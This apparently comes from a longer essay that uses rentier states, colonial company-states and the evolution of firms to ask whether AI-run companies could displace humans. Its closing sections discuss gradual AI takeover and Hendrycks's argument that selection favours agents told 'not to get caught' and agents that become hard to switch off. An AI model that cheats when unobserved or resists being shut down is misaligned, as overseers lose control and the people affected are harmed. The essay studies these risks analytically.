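Some governments already raise little money from their citizens. Saudi Arabia, for example, relies largely on oil revenue and does not tax its citizens' wages. Political scientists call such countries rentier states, and some think a government that does not need to tax its people has no need to listen to them.

Michael Ross tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he accounted for income, religion and region. Ross found some evidence for three explanations. Oil let governments keep taxes low and buy support, it paid for police and soldiers, and it made countries rich without moving people into the education and work that tend to go with demands for democracy. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the idea to AI in *The Intelligence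 Curse* (2025), arguing that governments and companies that earn their money from AI will lose their reason to invest in people.

Serious critics dispute the evidence that oil makes countries less democratic. Oil-rich countries may have been undemocratic for other reasons, and many were undemocratic before anyone drilled there. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) therefore compared each country with its own past, using records that go back as far as 1800. They found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make a country less democratic, and sometimes went with more democracy. Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the data and replied that the harm began only around 1980. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the oil and began collecting the profit themselves.

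If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who receives the money. A government that owned the AI systems would be in the position of an oil state after nationalisation, and would need its citizens less. One that taxed private AI companies would also need its citizens less, but it would depend on those companies, so their lobbying would carry even more weight.

Norway is the usual counterexample. It was a stable democracy when prospectors found a large oilfield in its waters in 1969, and it has remained one, with high taxes and a public fund that invests the oil money for later generations. This suggests that people who already control their government can keep control when they stop being its main source of income. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army, and they still pay a great deal of tax. No oil state's government has yet been able to do without its people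 altogether, so these countries don't show what would happen if one could.

Qatar is a harder case for the view that people have influence because others need them. Foreigners make up about 90% of its residents and 95% of its workers. The country could not function without them, yet they have hardly any political power, and many have worked in dangerous heat for low pay. Qatari citizens do far less of the essential work but live very comfortably, because the state counts them as the people it exists for.

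If humans could keep that position once AI did the work, they might live as Qatari citizens do. That would be better than the theory of dependence allows, but it would do little for a garment worker in Bangladesh if the AI companies were in California. Qatari citizens also have little say in how their emir governs, so humans could live comfortably and still undergo relative displacement.

### Which ties a legislature can keep

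A state needs wage taxes, soldiers and officials mostly for technical reasons, and that need lasts until machines can do the work, or generate the revenue, at a lower cost. A parliament could require human soldiers or caseworkers by law, and might be wise to, but the state would have to keep paying for workers it no longer needed while rival states did not.

The legal ties are different because no improvement in AI can remove them. However capable an agent becomes, it cannot register a company unless a registry accepts the form, or collect a debt through a court that refuses to hear its case. A legislature can keep requiring companies to have a human director with real control and an owner who is liable. It can also reserve votes for humans and bar AI agents from owning property in their own name. Voters would probably support this. In a June 2026 poll quoted in the Future of Life Institute's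 *Should AIs be people too*, 77% of registered American voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11% said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood.

Keeping the rules would put a country at some economic disadvantage. If it required a human to approve every large contract, its companies would be slower than those of a country that didn't, as with the two freight companies. If it refused to register AI-run companies, it would lose the registration fees to a place that allowed them. But a government can apply its rules to any company that sells within its borders, wherever the company is registered, as the European Union does with data protection. If the EU required companies to have an accountable human, an AI-run company registered in the Marshall Islands would need one to sell to European customers.

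Legal enforcement works best on companies that want something the state controls, such as customers, land or a bank account. It works less well on a company that trades only with similar companies and keeps its money in cryptocurrency, though even that company has servers in some state's territory, where police can unplug them. The state also has to be stronger than the company where the company operates, and states were often not stronger than the chartered trading companies in the places where those companies operated.

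## When companies governed territory

In 1602 the Dutch parliament chartered the Dutch East India Company and let it make treaties, build forts and wage war in Asia. Historians use the term company-state for a chartered company that also governed territory and kept an army. Unlike most companies today, company-states also dealt with people who could not sue, vote, quit or shop elsewhere, and who lived months by sea from any court that might have helped them. Their record is the closest thing in history to a test of what companies do without the usual restraints.

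Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Leggett (2021) that where the law is weak, companies can be legally obliged to harm people if this benefits their shareholders. Courts today usually give directors more freedom than that. But company-states made the law themselves in much of their territory, so they did not need to look for weak laws.

### Nutmeg on the Banda Islands

In the early seventeenth century, nutmeg grew only on the Banda Islands, a small group in what is now eastern Indonesia. The islanders sold it to Javanese, Malay and English traders as well as to the Dutch. The Dutch company wanted to be the only buyer. It pressed the islands' leaders into a series of treaties that promised it the whole crop, but the islanders kept selling to others.

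In 1621 the company's governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, arrived with fifteen large ships and 1,655 men, the largest force it had ever assembled. *Spice War* (Mostert, 2023) describes what followed. After some days of fighting on Lontor, the main island, most communities surrendered, but many people fled into the mountains. Coen's men seized 47 leaders and tortured them into confessing to a plot. Three died under torture, and the company's Japanese mercenaries executed the other 44. The soldiers then cut off the mountains and waited for the rainy season to end. When they went in, they found that thousands had died of hunger and disease.

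Historians often estimate that 15,000 people lived on the islands before the conquest and 1,000 afterwards. Winn (2010), in *Slavery and cultural creativity in the Banda Islands*, cautions that some of the 15,000 may have been visiting traders, and that nobody knows how many of the missing died and how many escaped. Ships from Makassar, a rival trading power, picked up about 1,500 refugees off the island of Seram. A history by Marjolein van Pagee, covered in the Jakarta Post's *New book offers new perspective on Banda massacre* (2024), tells how the refugees' descendants kept their culture alive. A German employee of the company counted 560 native Bandanese still on the islands in the 1630s. Half were enslaved, and there were almost three adult women for every man. *Genocide in the Spice Islands* (2023), a chapter in a Cambridge history of genocide, concludes that the conquest destroyed Bandanese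 civilisation on the islands.

Coen had the support of the directors, who wrote to him from the Netherlands in 1615 that they thought it wise to conquer the Bandanese, kill or drive out their leaders, and repopulate the land. *Slavery and the perkeniersstelsel on the Banda Islands in the 1690's* (Berends, 2020), a study of the plantation system that followed, quotes the letter.

The company divided the land into 68 plots and assigned them to its former employees, with about 25 enslaved workers on each. It kept some Bandanese to teach the newcomers how to grow nutmeg. Later in the century, it needed about 200 more enslaved people each year, or one in twenty, to keep their number at 4,000.

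The company depended completely on the islands' trees but hardly at all on the people who had tended them. The Bandanese were the world's only sellers of nutmeg and used their strong bargaining position, but this did not protect them, because the company could take the trees and find other workers. The high price in Europe depended on keeping out other buyers, and the company was not mainly trying to save money on the crop. In 1641 it sold nutmeg for about 53 times what it had paid the planters, so paying them double would have cost only about 2% of the difference.

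The planters then had the same bargaining position the islanders had held. They knew the company had no other source of nutmeg, and according to Berends they lived extravagantly, demanded better prices and disputed who owned the land. The company argued with them but did not send a fleet. The planters were its former employees, and most were European.

Some officials had opposed Coen. Steven van der Hagen, the governor of Ambon, a nearby group of clove-growing islands, warned that driving away Asian traders would turn people there against the Dutch, but he carried out his orders. Artus Gijsels, the second-in-command there, complained that the company had forced up the price of rice from 20 reals to as much as 60. By the time Coen sailed for Banda, his outspoken critics had all left Asia. Even Gijsels thought a war against the Bandanese was necessary, though he probably wrote an anonymous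 pamphlet that condemned how Coen fought it.

The company later did much the same in West Seram. Waasdorp (2023), an article on Mostert's research, reports that by 1655 the company had scattered the few remaining inhabitants among households on other islands. Some of its officials were horrified, while others thought Coen's methods were effective.

Those methods sometimes hurt the company's business. The clove growers around Ambon, unlike the Bandanese, still had other buyers and some armed protection from Makassar. They responded to the company's pressure by selling to its rivals, and by 1625 the company had too few cloves to ship any to the Netherlands.

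### Taxes in Bengal

The English East India Company began as a buyer of Indian cloth and spices. In 1765, after its army had defeated the Mughal emperor and his allies, the emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring Bihar, where about 30 million people lived. The company could then buy Bengal's cloth with Bengal's own taxes instead of silver shipped from Europe, so it no longer had to offer the region anything in return. A local ruler, the nawab, remained formally responsible for courts and policing.

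The rains failed in Bengal in 1768 and again in 1769. As many as ten million people, a third of the population, died in the famine, according to the Environment & Society Portal. It attributes the scale of the disaster to British economic and administrative policies as well as to drought. The estimate of one third goes back to Warren Hastings, who became the company's governor in Bengal in 1772. The historian Rajat Datta has since argued for a far lower figure of about 1.2 million.

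The company kept collecting taxes during the famine. In *The Annals of Rural Bengal* (1868), the British official W. W. Hunter found that the company excused less than 5% of the land tax in the worst year and raised the tax by 10% for the next. Its net revenue rose from about 15.3 million rupees in 1768–69 to 15.7 million in 1771–72. The tax per survivor therefore rose by more than half if a third of the people died, or by about 7% if Datta's lower estimate of deaths is right. In 1771 the company also raised its dividend to 12.5%.

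This is puzzling if companies look after the people they depend on, since the company relied on farmers for tax. Adam Smith's explanation in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) describes an agency problem. The company needed Bengal's farmers for decades, but the people making its decisions needed them for only a few years. Its officials in India wanted to make a fortune and go home, and once they had left, it would not matter to them if an earthquake swallowed the whole country. Smith thought many shareholders cared less about the dividend than about the chance to find jobs in India for their friends.

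The farmers who survived gained some bargaining power. Hunter describes landlords with empty fields competing for tenants by offering lower rents. The company's need for farmers therefore helped them somewhat, but only after the famine had made them scarce.

### Rubber in the Congo

In 1885 the European powers recognised King Leopold II of Belgium as the ruler of the Congo Free State, which he ran as his private property. In 1892 he gave two new companies, Abir and the Société Anversoise, control of large areas of forest. They could tax the inhabitants, and they collected the tax in rubber. Leopold's state supplied the companies with weapons and later held half the shares in Abir.

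The rubber came from wild vines scattered through the forest. No machine could collect it, and the companies had no other workers who knew the forest, so they depended almost completely on the labour of local people, which they obtained by force. Armed guards held women hostage until their husbands brought in enough rubber, and flogged or shot people who fell short. Soldiers sometimes cut off the hands of the dead to prove they had not wasted cartridges. In *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998), Adam Hochschild calculates that in 1897 Abir spent 1.35 francs to collect and ship a kilogram of rubber that could sell in Antwerp for as much as 10 francs.

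Nobody took a census of the Congo until the 1920s, so estimates of how far its population fell under Leopold range from 1.2 million to 10 million. These figures include deaths from disease and a fall in births. The companies were responsible for only part of the decline, because they controlled only some of the territory and Leopold's own officials used similar methods elsewhere.

People gain influence from a company's need for their work only if they can withhold that work. The Congo is the hardest of the three cases for the view that companies treat people well because they need their work. Abir needed Congolese villagers at least as much as Ford needed its workers in 1914. Ford raised wages because its workers could quit, but the villagers could not quit because the guards were holding their families hostage.

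Many villagers fled or fought back. Others cut down whole vines to meet their quotas faster. This killed the plants, and the company forbade it, but forced workers had no reason to care about the next harvest. Output collapsed, and in 1906 both companies handed their territories back to Leopold's state.

### How company rule ended

News of the Bengal famine set off a debate in Europe about whether a company should govern India, but the British Parliament got its first real opportunity to intervene in 1772, when the company could not pay its bills. Parliament lent the company £1.4 million the following year and began to take control.

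| Year | What Parliament did |
|---|---|
| 1773 | Created a governor-general and a royal court in Calcutta, and made the directors show ministers their letters about taxes and war |
| 1784 | Gave a government board in London power over the company's political decisions |
| 1813 | Ended the company's monopoly of trade with India, except in tea |
| 1833 | Ended its remaining trade, leaving it only to govern |
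| 1858 | Transferred India to the Crown |

The process took 85 years, longer than it later took to bring tobacco or leaded petrol under control. The company had to ask Parliament to renew its charter every 20 years, which gave Parliament an advantage that regulators seldom have today.

The final step followed a revolt by the company's own soldiers. The company held India with an army in which Indian soldiers outnumbered British ones by at least five to one. In May 1857 soldiers at Meerut, near Delhi, rebelled. They had many grievances, and had heard a rumour that the cartridges for their new rifles were greased with the fat of cows and pigs, which would have offended both Hindus and Muslims. Most regiments in the company's Bengal army mutinied or had to be disarmed. The British put down the uprising with great brutality, but they still depended on Indian soldiers, recruited largely in the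 Punjab, alongside troops from Britain.

The rebels lost, but their revolt made company rule impossible to defend in London. Unlike the farmers of 1770, they had weapons and training and could refuse orders together. If machines had done the company's fighting, it would not have been vulnerable to such a revolt.

In the Dutch case, a war with Britain and mounting debts ruined the company, and the state took it over in 1796. This did little for the people working on Banda, because the state kept the plantations and the slavery. According to the Atlas of Mutual Heritage's *Banda Lontor*, the plantation system lasted until 1873, two and a half centuries after Coen's conquest.

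Public campaigning mattered most in the Congo. In the late 1890s Edmund Morel, a clerk at a British shipping company, noticed that ships arrived in Antwerp full of rubber and ivory but left carrying mainly guns and ammunition. He concluded that nobody was paying the people who collected the rubber. In 1904 the British government published a damning report by its consul, Roger Casement, and Morel helped found the Congo Reform Association. The missionary Alice Seeley Harris took the campaign's most famous photograph, which shows a man named Nsala looking at the severed hand and foot of his five-year-old daughter. Abir's guards had killed her because her village was late with its rubber.

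Leopold paid for his own propaganda, but in 1908 he had to give the Congo up to the Belgian government. This ended the worst abuses, though not all forced labour. Congolese witnesses supplied much of the evidence of the abuses, but they could not vote in Britain or Belgium, so they depended on strangers there to take up their cause.

### Who displaced whom

The Bandanese suffered absolute displacement. A company took the land they lived on, and most of those who stayed died or became slaves. The corporate precedent is reassuring only where the law protected people, or where they could at least refuse to work and find another buyer. Without these protections, companies did terrible things within a few years of gaining the power to do so.

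Yet people did this to other people. Directors wrote the letter of 1615, Coen commanded the fleet, and shareholders collected the dividends. The companies also had to keep many people satisfied, including sailors, soldiers, planters and lenders. All three cases are therefore evidence that some people can use a company to displace others, not that a company can displace people in general. Spanish conquerors, acting for the Crown rather than a company, also destroyed societies across the Americas. The desire for conquest was much older than the corporate form, which made it easier to raise money for a distant conquest and let a shareholder in Amsterdam profit from Banda without ever seeing it.

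Company-states also heeded governments that could hurt them. By 1618 the Dutch and English companies were at war in Asia while their countries were at peace in Europe. The two governments stopped the fighting in 1619 with a treaty that gave the English a third of the spice trade. Coen was furious and obstructed English traders in every way he could, just short of breaking the treaty, Mostert writes. In 1623 Dutch officials on Ambon executed ten Englishmen whom they suspected of plotting to seize the fort. England pursued the matter for decades, and in 1654 the Dutch agreed to compensate the men's heirs. No government was able to hold the company accountable for what it had done to the Bandanese in 1621.

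*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a 2026 essay on historical parallels to superintelligent AI, uses the English East India Company as an example of control shifting gradually. People might introduce AI systems to manage trade, logistics or finance, and the systems might end up governing, as the company did, without any single coup. The comparison fits the century and a half in which the company went from buying cloth to collecting taxes. But the company won its taxing power with an army, and an AI system that scheduled deliveries would have nothing comparable unless somebody also gave it control over force or the people who wield it. Banda is a much weaker example of gradual change, because Coen conquered Lontor in a single campaign.

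If AI-run companies no longer needed human workers, most people might be in a position like that of the Bandanese, living on land that others could use more profitably. They would start with a great advantage, because they already have courts, police and armies. But these would help only as long as states remained stronger than the companies and kept siding with people.

### Whether states are the better comparison

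In the reply to Grace mentioned earlier, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum made a similar point, arguing that governments are more dangerous than companies because they are more powerful. The reader's main example is that several governments have built large stocks of nuclear weapons and have apparently come close to using them. The reader adds that governments would obviously not let a company keep a nuclear arsenal, but some companies might well keep one if they could. Powerful states may also stop any company that threatens to become a rival.

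If so, modern companies behave well partly because states are strong, and their record doesn't show how they would behave with as little restraint as company-states had. The nuclear example supports this, since private contractors have helped to build American warheads for decades, but the government owns every one of them.

States have a much bloodier record than companies. The famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward killed perhaps 30 million people between 1959 and 1961, and Nazi Germany murdered about six million Jews. India also continued to suffer famines after the Crown replaced the company. Between 5.6 million and 9.6 million people died in the famine of 1876–78, and History Ireland's *Demographic crisis* puts the deaths in Bengal in 1943–44 at more than two million. *Demographic crisis* notes that Indians and Bangladeshis remember both Bengal famines as colonial ones, blaming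 the first on the company's greed and the second on a government too busy with the Second World War to care.

Scholars dispute how much blame the colonial state deserves for the famines. In Developing Economics' *Colonialism and Indian Famines* (2023), the economic historian Tirthankar Roy argues that extreme droughts set off the famines of the late nineteenth century. He adds that such droughts were not uncommon in the region, and that what needs explaining is why they stopped causing mass deaths after 1900.

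History is more encouraging about what restrains states. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that no independent democracy with a fairly free press has ever had a major famine, because its government would have to face the newspapers and then the voters. India has had no famine on the scale of 1943 since it became independent in 1947. Votes cannot fully explain this, because the improvement Roy describes began under a government that Indians had not elected. But votes gave people in Bengal a form of explicit control that they had lacked under the company in 1770 and under the Crown in 1943.

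The forum reply also points out that no government has ever ruled everybody, and that none seems to last forever. Its writer thinks it plausible, though not probable, that new technology could change both facts, and is unsure whether the history of governments strengthens or weakens the case for worrying about AI. That uncertainty is reasonable, because states have been more dangerous than companies, yet people have survived them and often brought them under control.

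Some of that survival has depended on individuals. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it to be a false alarm and told his superiors so. He was right, and nobody knows what they would have done if he had reported the warning as genuine. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but every nuclear-armed state has had people like Petrov involved between warning and launch.

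States have also competed with each other, which has both helped and harmed their citizens. MacInnes and others (2024), cited by Kulveit and colleagues, argue that competition between states strongly influences how far they support human flourishing. Competition helped British soldiers win the vote in 1918, because the state had needed them to fight. It also helped bring the Dutch and English companies to Banda.

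## Why competition among companies has been slow to select against humans

Over the centuries, competition among companies has pushed people out of particular jobs but never out of companies altogether, even though a company that needed no people could undercut any rival that still paid wages. The main reason is that no company could run without people, however strong the competition. Another may be that competition improves companies slowly, because they are bad at copying one another. AI could let companies run without people and copy one another better.

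### What selection needs

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Members of a population must differ, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must multiply faster than others. None of these conditions requires genes. If some hauliers let software sign their contracts, keep doing so as they expand, and expand faster than hauliers who wait for a manager to sign, the practice will spread even if most people in the industry dislike it.

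The geneticist George Price put the idea into an equation in 1970. In its simplest form, the change in the average value of a trait equals the covariance between the trait and relative growth, a measure of how far the two vary together. Imagine 100 lorries, 10 of which belong to hauliers that use the software. If those hauliers add 10% to their fleets in a year and the others add none, their share rises from 10% to 10.9% (11 lorries out of 101). The equation multiplies the share with the trait (0.1) by the share without it (0.9) and the gap in growth (0.1), then divides by the average growth factor (1.01). This also gives a rise of 0.9 percentage points.

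The simple equation works only if a trait passes intact from parent to offspring. In his 2007 essay *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that company traits are not passed on this faithfully. Much of a company's character comes from a few senior people, who can't be copied when it sets up a subsidiary. If each new company kept half of its parent's advantage, only about 6% would be left after four generations. If each kept 99.9%, about 90% would be left after a hundred. DNA is copied far more accurately than that, with roughly one error per hundred million letters in each generation.

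Competition still removes incompetent companies, but Yudkowsky compares this to the way long-lived stars are easier to find in the sky, which doesn't make new stars burn longer. He argues that most of what is clever about a company is there because somebody thought of it, and that bankruptcy only weeds out some of the worst ideas.

### Skills that leave with the staff

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that companies vary and face selection but cannot replicate, because they are made of people and have no "corporate DNA" to copy. He uses this to explain why descendants of the best company of fifty years ago have not taken over every industry.

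Differences between companies last surprisingly long. The economist Chad Syverson found that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a factory near the top of the range makes almost twice as much as one near the bottom from the same labour, machines and materials. In an experiment published in 2013, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave randomly chosen Indian textile factories free advice on basic management, such as recording defects and tracking stock. Productivity rose 17% in the first year. When the researchers returned nine years after the experiment, those factories had dropped about half the new practices, often because a manager had left. Many practices had spread to other factories in the same company, but few had reached other companies.

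Branwen slightly overstates how hard it is to copy a company. McDonald's has opened tens of thousands of similar restaurants, mostly by writing down exactly how to run one and letting other people own them. Companies can copy what they can write in a manual, but they find it much harder to copy a good research laboratory or the judgement of a buyer who knows which suppliers to trust.

A company also doesn't need to copy its rival's culture if it can buy the same machine. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Farmers differed as much as ever in skill, but any of them could buy a tractor. Companies' difficulty in copying each other therefore protects people less than it might seem to. A company that can rent an AI agent as good as its accountants doesn't need to learn how its most efficient rival runs its accounts department.

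### How long companies live

*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) measured how quickly companies disappear, using sales records for 26,561 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. It counted a company as born when it first reported sales and as dead when it stopped reporting them.

Many companies were still alive in 2009, so nobody knew their full lifespans. Counting only the companies that had died gave an estimated half-life (the time it takes for half of a group to die) of about 7 years, which was too low because it left out the most durable companies. Three methods that included the survivors gave between 10.5 and 12 years. If the risk of death stays constant at *λ* a year, a fraction e^(−*λt*) of companies survives for *t* years, and the half-life is 0.693 / *λ*. One of the three methods put *λ* at 0.058, or a little under 6% a year.

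This turnover overstates how often companies fail. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of the departures from the stock market, while bankruptcy and liquidation together accounted for only 8%. A company bought by a rival may have been the better run of the two.

Old companies also faced about the same risk of dying as young ones. If some companies were much fitter than others and stayed that way, the weak would tend to die first, so the risk would fall as a group aged. The flat risk suggests that good management either does not last or does not protect a company for long, though this is weak evidence because different effects of age could cancel each other out. The pattern does not hold for very old companies. Daepp and colleagues calculated that none of the world's companies should reach the age of 200, yet several in Japan and Europe have. The Japanese company Kongo Gumi dated from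 578 and went into liquidation in 2006.

Companies listed on the stock market have already survived their riskiest years. *On the Mortality of Companies* covers start-ups, using groups of more than 500,000 American companies founded in the same year. Companies founded since 1994 have lasted longer than those in a smaller set of records from 1947 to 1954. On this evidence, competition has not been putting new companies out of business any faster than it used to.

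### Why no company makes everything

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase explained why a company that beat all its rivals would not keep growing until it ran the whole economy. To buy from outside, a company has to find a supplier, agree a price and check the goods. Making things itself avoids this work but adds the cost of organising more people. A company should grow until one more task would cost as much to organise inside as to buy.

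For example, a furniture maker needs hinges, which cost £1,000 to produce whoever makes them. Finding and checking a supplier adds £200, while hiring and supervising its own hinge-makers would add £300, so the company buys the hinges. If hiring and supervision added only £100, it would make them itself.

Supervision gets harder as companies grow. Ten people form 45 possible pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so the number of relationships that could go wrong grows much faster than the staff. A hierarchy reduces that number, but messages can get lost as they pass up and down it. In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching *Challenger* in unusually cold weather. Their managers overruled them, and the NASA officials who gave final approval never learned of the objection. The launch went ahead, and all seven astronauts died.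 Agency problems make supervision harder still, because a department head may care more about enlarging the department than about improving the company.

These inefficiencies have helped people outside the companies by limiting how large each company grows. A customer can usually go to a rival, a supplier can refuse a contract, and a regulator can compare one company's conduct with another's. When the American government brought its antitrust case against AT&T, it could draw on complaints from MCI, a rival that would not have existed if one company had made everything.

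### A company that can copy its staff

AI agents would be much easier to copy than people. *What fully automated firms will look like*, a 2025 essay by Dwarkesh Patel, describes a future Google that replaces its 30,000 middle managers with copies of one AI chief executive. The copies would all have the same plan, and the original could learn from everything they saw. Google could also copy a whole team that works well and give each copy a different project. Training the first agent might be expensive, but another copy would cost only the computing power to run it. Patel is only 25% sure that this is roughly how such companies will work.

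The computer engineer Wei Dai made a related argument in 2019, in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. Many industries already reward size, but people with different interests waste effort monitoring, bargaining with and protecting themselves from one another. If every worker were an AI system faithful to the chief executive, nearly all of that waste would disappear and companies could grow far larger. Dai sees no efficiency reason why copies of one system should not run the entire economy. He thinks a country might even nationalise all its industry and put one AI system in charge, to outcompete countries that did not.

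Nick Bostrom had noticed the same advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014), and saw that it could also help a project keep secrets. An AI system's parts need not have private wishes, so it would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire or bribe. The conflicts of interest that make human companies inefficient also lead some employees, such as Jeffrey Wigand, to expose their employers.

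Copies of one AI agent might disagree if a company gave them different goals. If it rewarded its purchasing agent for low prices and its production agent for few defects, the two could disagree over whether to buy cheap steel, just as human managers do. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If a thousand clerks each misread one form in a hundred, they will make about ten errors on a thousand forms, but a thousand copies of one agent might all misread the same unusual form. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, warn that such errors may not average out across an economy. They note that automated trading probably worsened the "flash crash" of 2010, when American shares lost about $1 trillion within 15 minutes.

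### A few giants or a faster contest

If the cost of organising people limits a company's size, lowering that cost should lead to bigger companies. In Hadfield and Koh's model, companies can merge to combine their abilities or split up to save on organisation. As AI lowers the cost of organising, the model economy shifts abruptly from many specialised companies to a few very large ones that operate across many industries.

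But AI could also make it cheaper to buy from outside. *Carlos Perez on How AI Agents May Dissolve the Corporation* summarises a paper which suggests that AI agents could make markets so efficient that companies start to crumble. The furniture maker's agent might find a supplier, negotiate and check the hinges for £5. If making them still required £50 of supervision, the company would have even less reason to make its own. Nobody yet knows whether AI will reduce the cost of buying from outside more than the cost of supervising work inside the company.

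Another weakness of very large companies, Branwen points out, is that their internal planning is fast but can drift away from reality. Profit and loss are a slow test, but one that is hard to game. Patel accepts this and therefore doubts that one giant company is inevitable, although he expects companies to become much larger.

Selection among many AI-run companies could be very fast. If a new practice gained 3% on its rivals in each round of competition, it would spread from 1% of an industry to half in about 155 rounds. That would take a century and a half at one round a year, but only three years at one round a week. A company could try a hundred versions of its sales department on Monday and run copies of the best one the following week. Selection requires differences between versions, but companies already give AI systems different instructions and retrain them for different jobs, so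 variation is unlikely to run out.

If many companies remained, each could still check the others, but all would be under pressure to drop any human who slowed them down. A single giant would be largely free of that pressure, and its owners could keep people involved if they wished. Everyone else would then depend on those owners, with no rival to turn to. Hendrycks's proposal for an AI "Leviathan", a coalition of AI systems that would restrain any member seeking too much power, faces the same difficulty because it works only while no member is stronger than all the others combined.

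Competition between many sellers can also weaken without a merger. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high without being told to collude. Outside the laboratory, a study of German petrol stations found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software.

### From one per cent to half

AI-run companies could come to dominate the economy by growing faster than the rest, even without a takeover or sudden change in the law. Let *s* be their share of output and *g* the difference between their continuously compounded yearly growth rate and everyone else's. The ratio of their output to everyone else's, *s* / (1 − *s*), grows by a factor of e^(*gt*) over *t* years. If they start with 1% of output, this ratio must grow 99-fold, from 1/99 to 1, before they produce half of everything, which takes ln(99) / *g*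 years.

| Growth gap | Years from 1% to 10% | Years from 1% to half | Years from 1% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 120 | 230 | 340 |
| 10 percentage points | 24 | 46 | 68 |
| 50 percentage points | 5 | 9 | 14 |

A share that grows from 1% to 50% spends more than half of that time below 10%. A small share is therefore little reassurance if the gap in growth rates is large and likely to last. The starting share matters less than the gap. With a gap of 10 percentage points a year, reaching 50% would take 46 years from 1% and 69 years from 0.1%.

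It is hard to know what gap to expect. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) examines the case for growth about ten times faster than is usual in rich countries, or perhaps 20% to 30% a year. A gap of 50 points would be larger than that. The review also considers what could slow growth, including regulation, tasks that are hard to automate and a preference for things made by people. Like the steel company and the robot maker, AI-run companies would also have to reinvest much of their profit, and they would have to find enough land, energy and chips. But a human-run company can become an AI-run one by replacing its staff, so AI-run companies' share could rise faster than in the table without any company going bankrupt.

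These are shares of output, and humans lose out only if they lack claims on that output. If people owned 80% of the AI-run companies and all of the others, they would still have a claim to 90% of output when AI-run companies produced half. If they owned none of the AI-run companies and could not tax them, they would have a claim to only half. Even then, if the rest of the economy grew by 2% a year, it would be about two and a half times its original size after 46 years. Humans would have a smaller share of output without becoming poorer, unless rising prices for land and electricity made some people poorer in absolute terms.

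Shareholders might also find it harder to exercise their legal ownership. Patel expects the agency problem to shrink inside AI-run companies but grow between the companies and their shareholders. The AI managers would know almost everything about the business, while the shareholders would know no more than they do now.

### Whether selection favours AI over humans

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition will favour AI agents that gain influence at people's expense, even if many developers try to build harmless ones.

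Hendrycks begins with the limits that companies set on their AI agents. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a less scrupulous rival tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also cheat when that is safe and profitable. It will tend to earn more, so other companies will copy it. Agents that become essential to daily operations are also harder to switch off, so they are more likely to stay in use. None of this requires the agents to be malicious. Hendrycks adds that AI generations could be minutes long, which would allow far more rounds of selection than companies have gone through.

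The weakest part of the argument is its use of the word "selfish". Hendrycks applies it to any behaviour that helps an AI system spread at others' expense, with or without intent, and says that an AI that takes over someone's job is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, extends the word to AI systems that help people develop more intelligent but less understandable ones. This usage is broad enough to cover washing machines, which spread at the expense of laundresses. Hendrycks makes a good case that AI will spread at the expense of human workers, but he gives less reason to accept his conclusion that the most influential agents will have no motivation to cooperate with people.

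One reply is that people choose which systems spread. Wolves became dogs partly because people kept the friendlier ones, and there are now far more dogs than wolves. Companies that buy AI agents also want ones that follow instructions. Hendrycks accepts that people might keep control of what succeeds, but thinks this is unlikely by default. Buyers can select only for what they can observe. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Customers had no way of noticing, and other people breathed most of the fumes. Regulators eventually caught the company in 2015.

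Regulation can also change which behavior is profitable. Airlines compete fiercely, but Hendrycks himself points out that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95% in 20 years under strict safety rules. He warns that aviation regulators learned from crashes, and that there may be fewer chances to learn with AI. Rules are weakest between rival states. In his example, a government at war may well give its AI weapons more freedom if it believes that doing so carries a 10% chance of losing control of them but that refusing would mean certain defeat.

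Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue that selection favours lasting companies that respond to liability. If they are right, selection does not always reward cheating, either. Hendrycks would still avoid giving AI systems rights for several decades, because rights would limit people's power to decide which systems survive. Salib and Goldstein propose almost the opposite.

Human oversight can be a selling point. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict oversight to lose ground to those that don't, but whether they do depends on how often the overseer prevents a mistake. If a reviewer costs a freight company $20 per contract and catches a $50,000 error in one contract out of every thousand, each review saves $50 on average. Customers should prefer the company that keeps the reviewer. If the AI improves and makes only one such error in ten thousand contracts, each review saves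 $5 on average but still costs $20. The company would then keep the reviewer only if customers would pay extra to have a person responsible, or if the law made its rivals keep theirs too.
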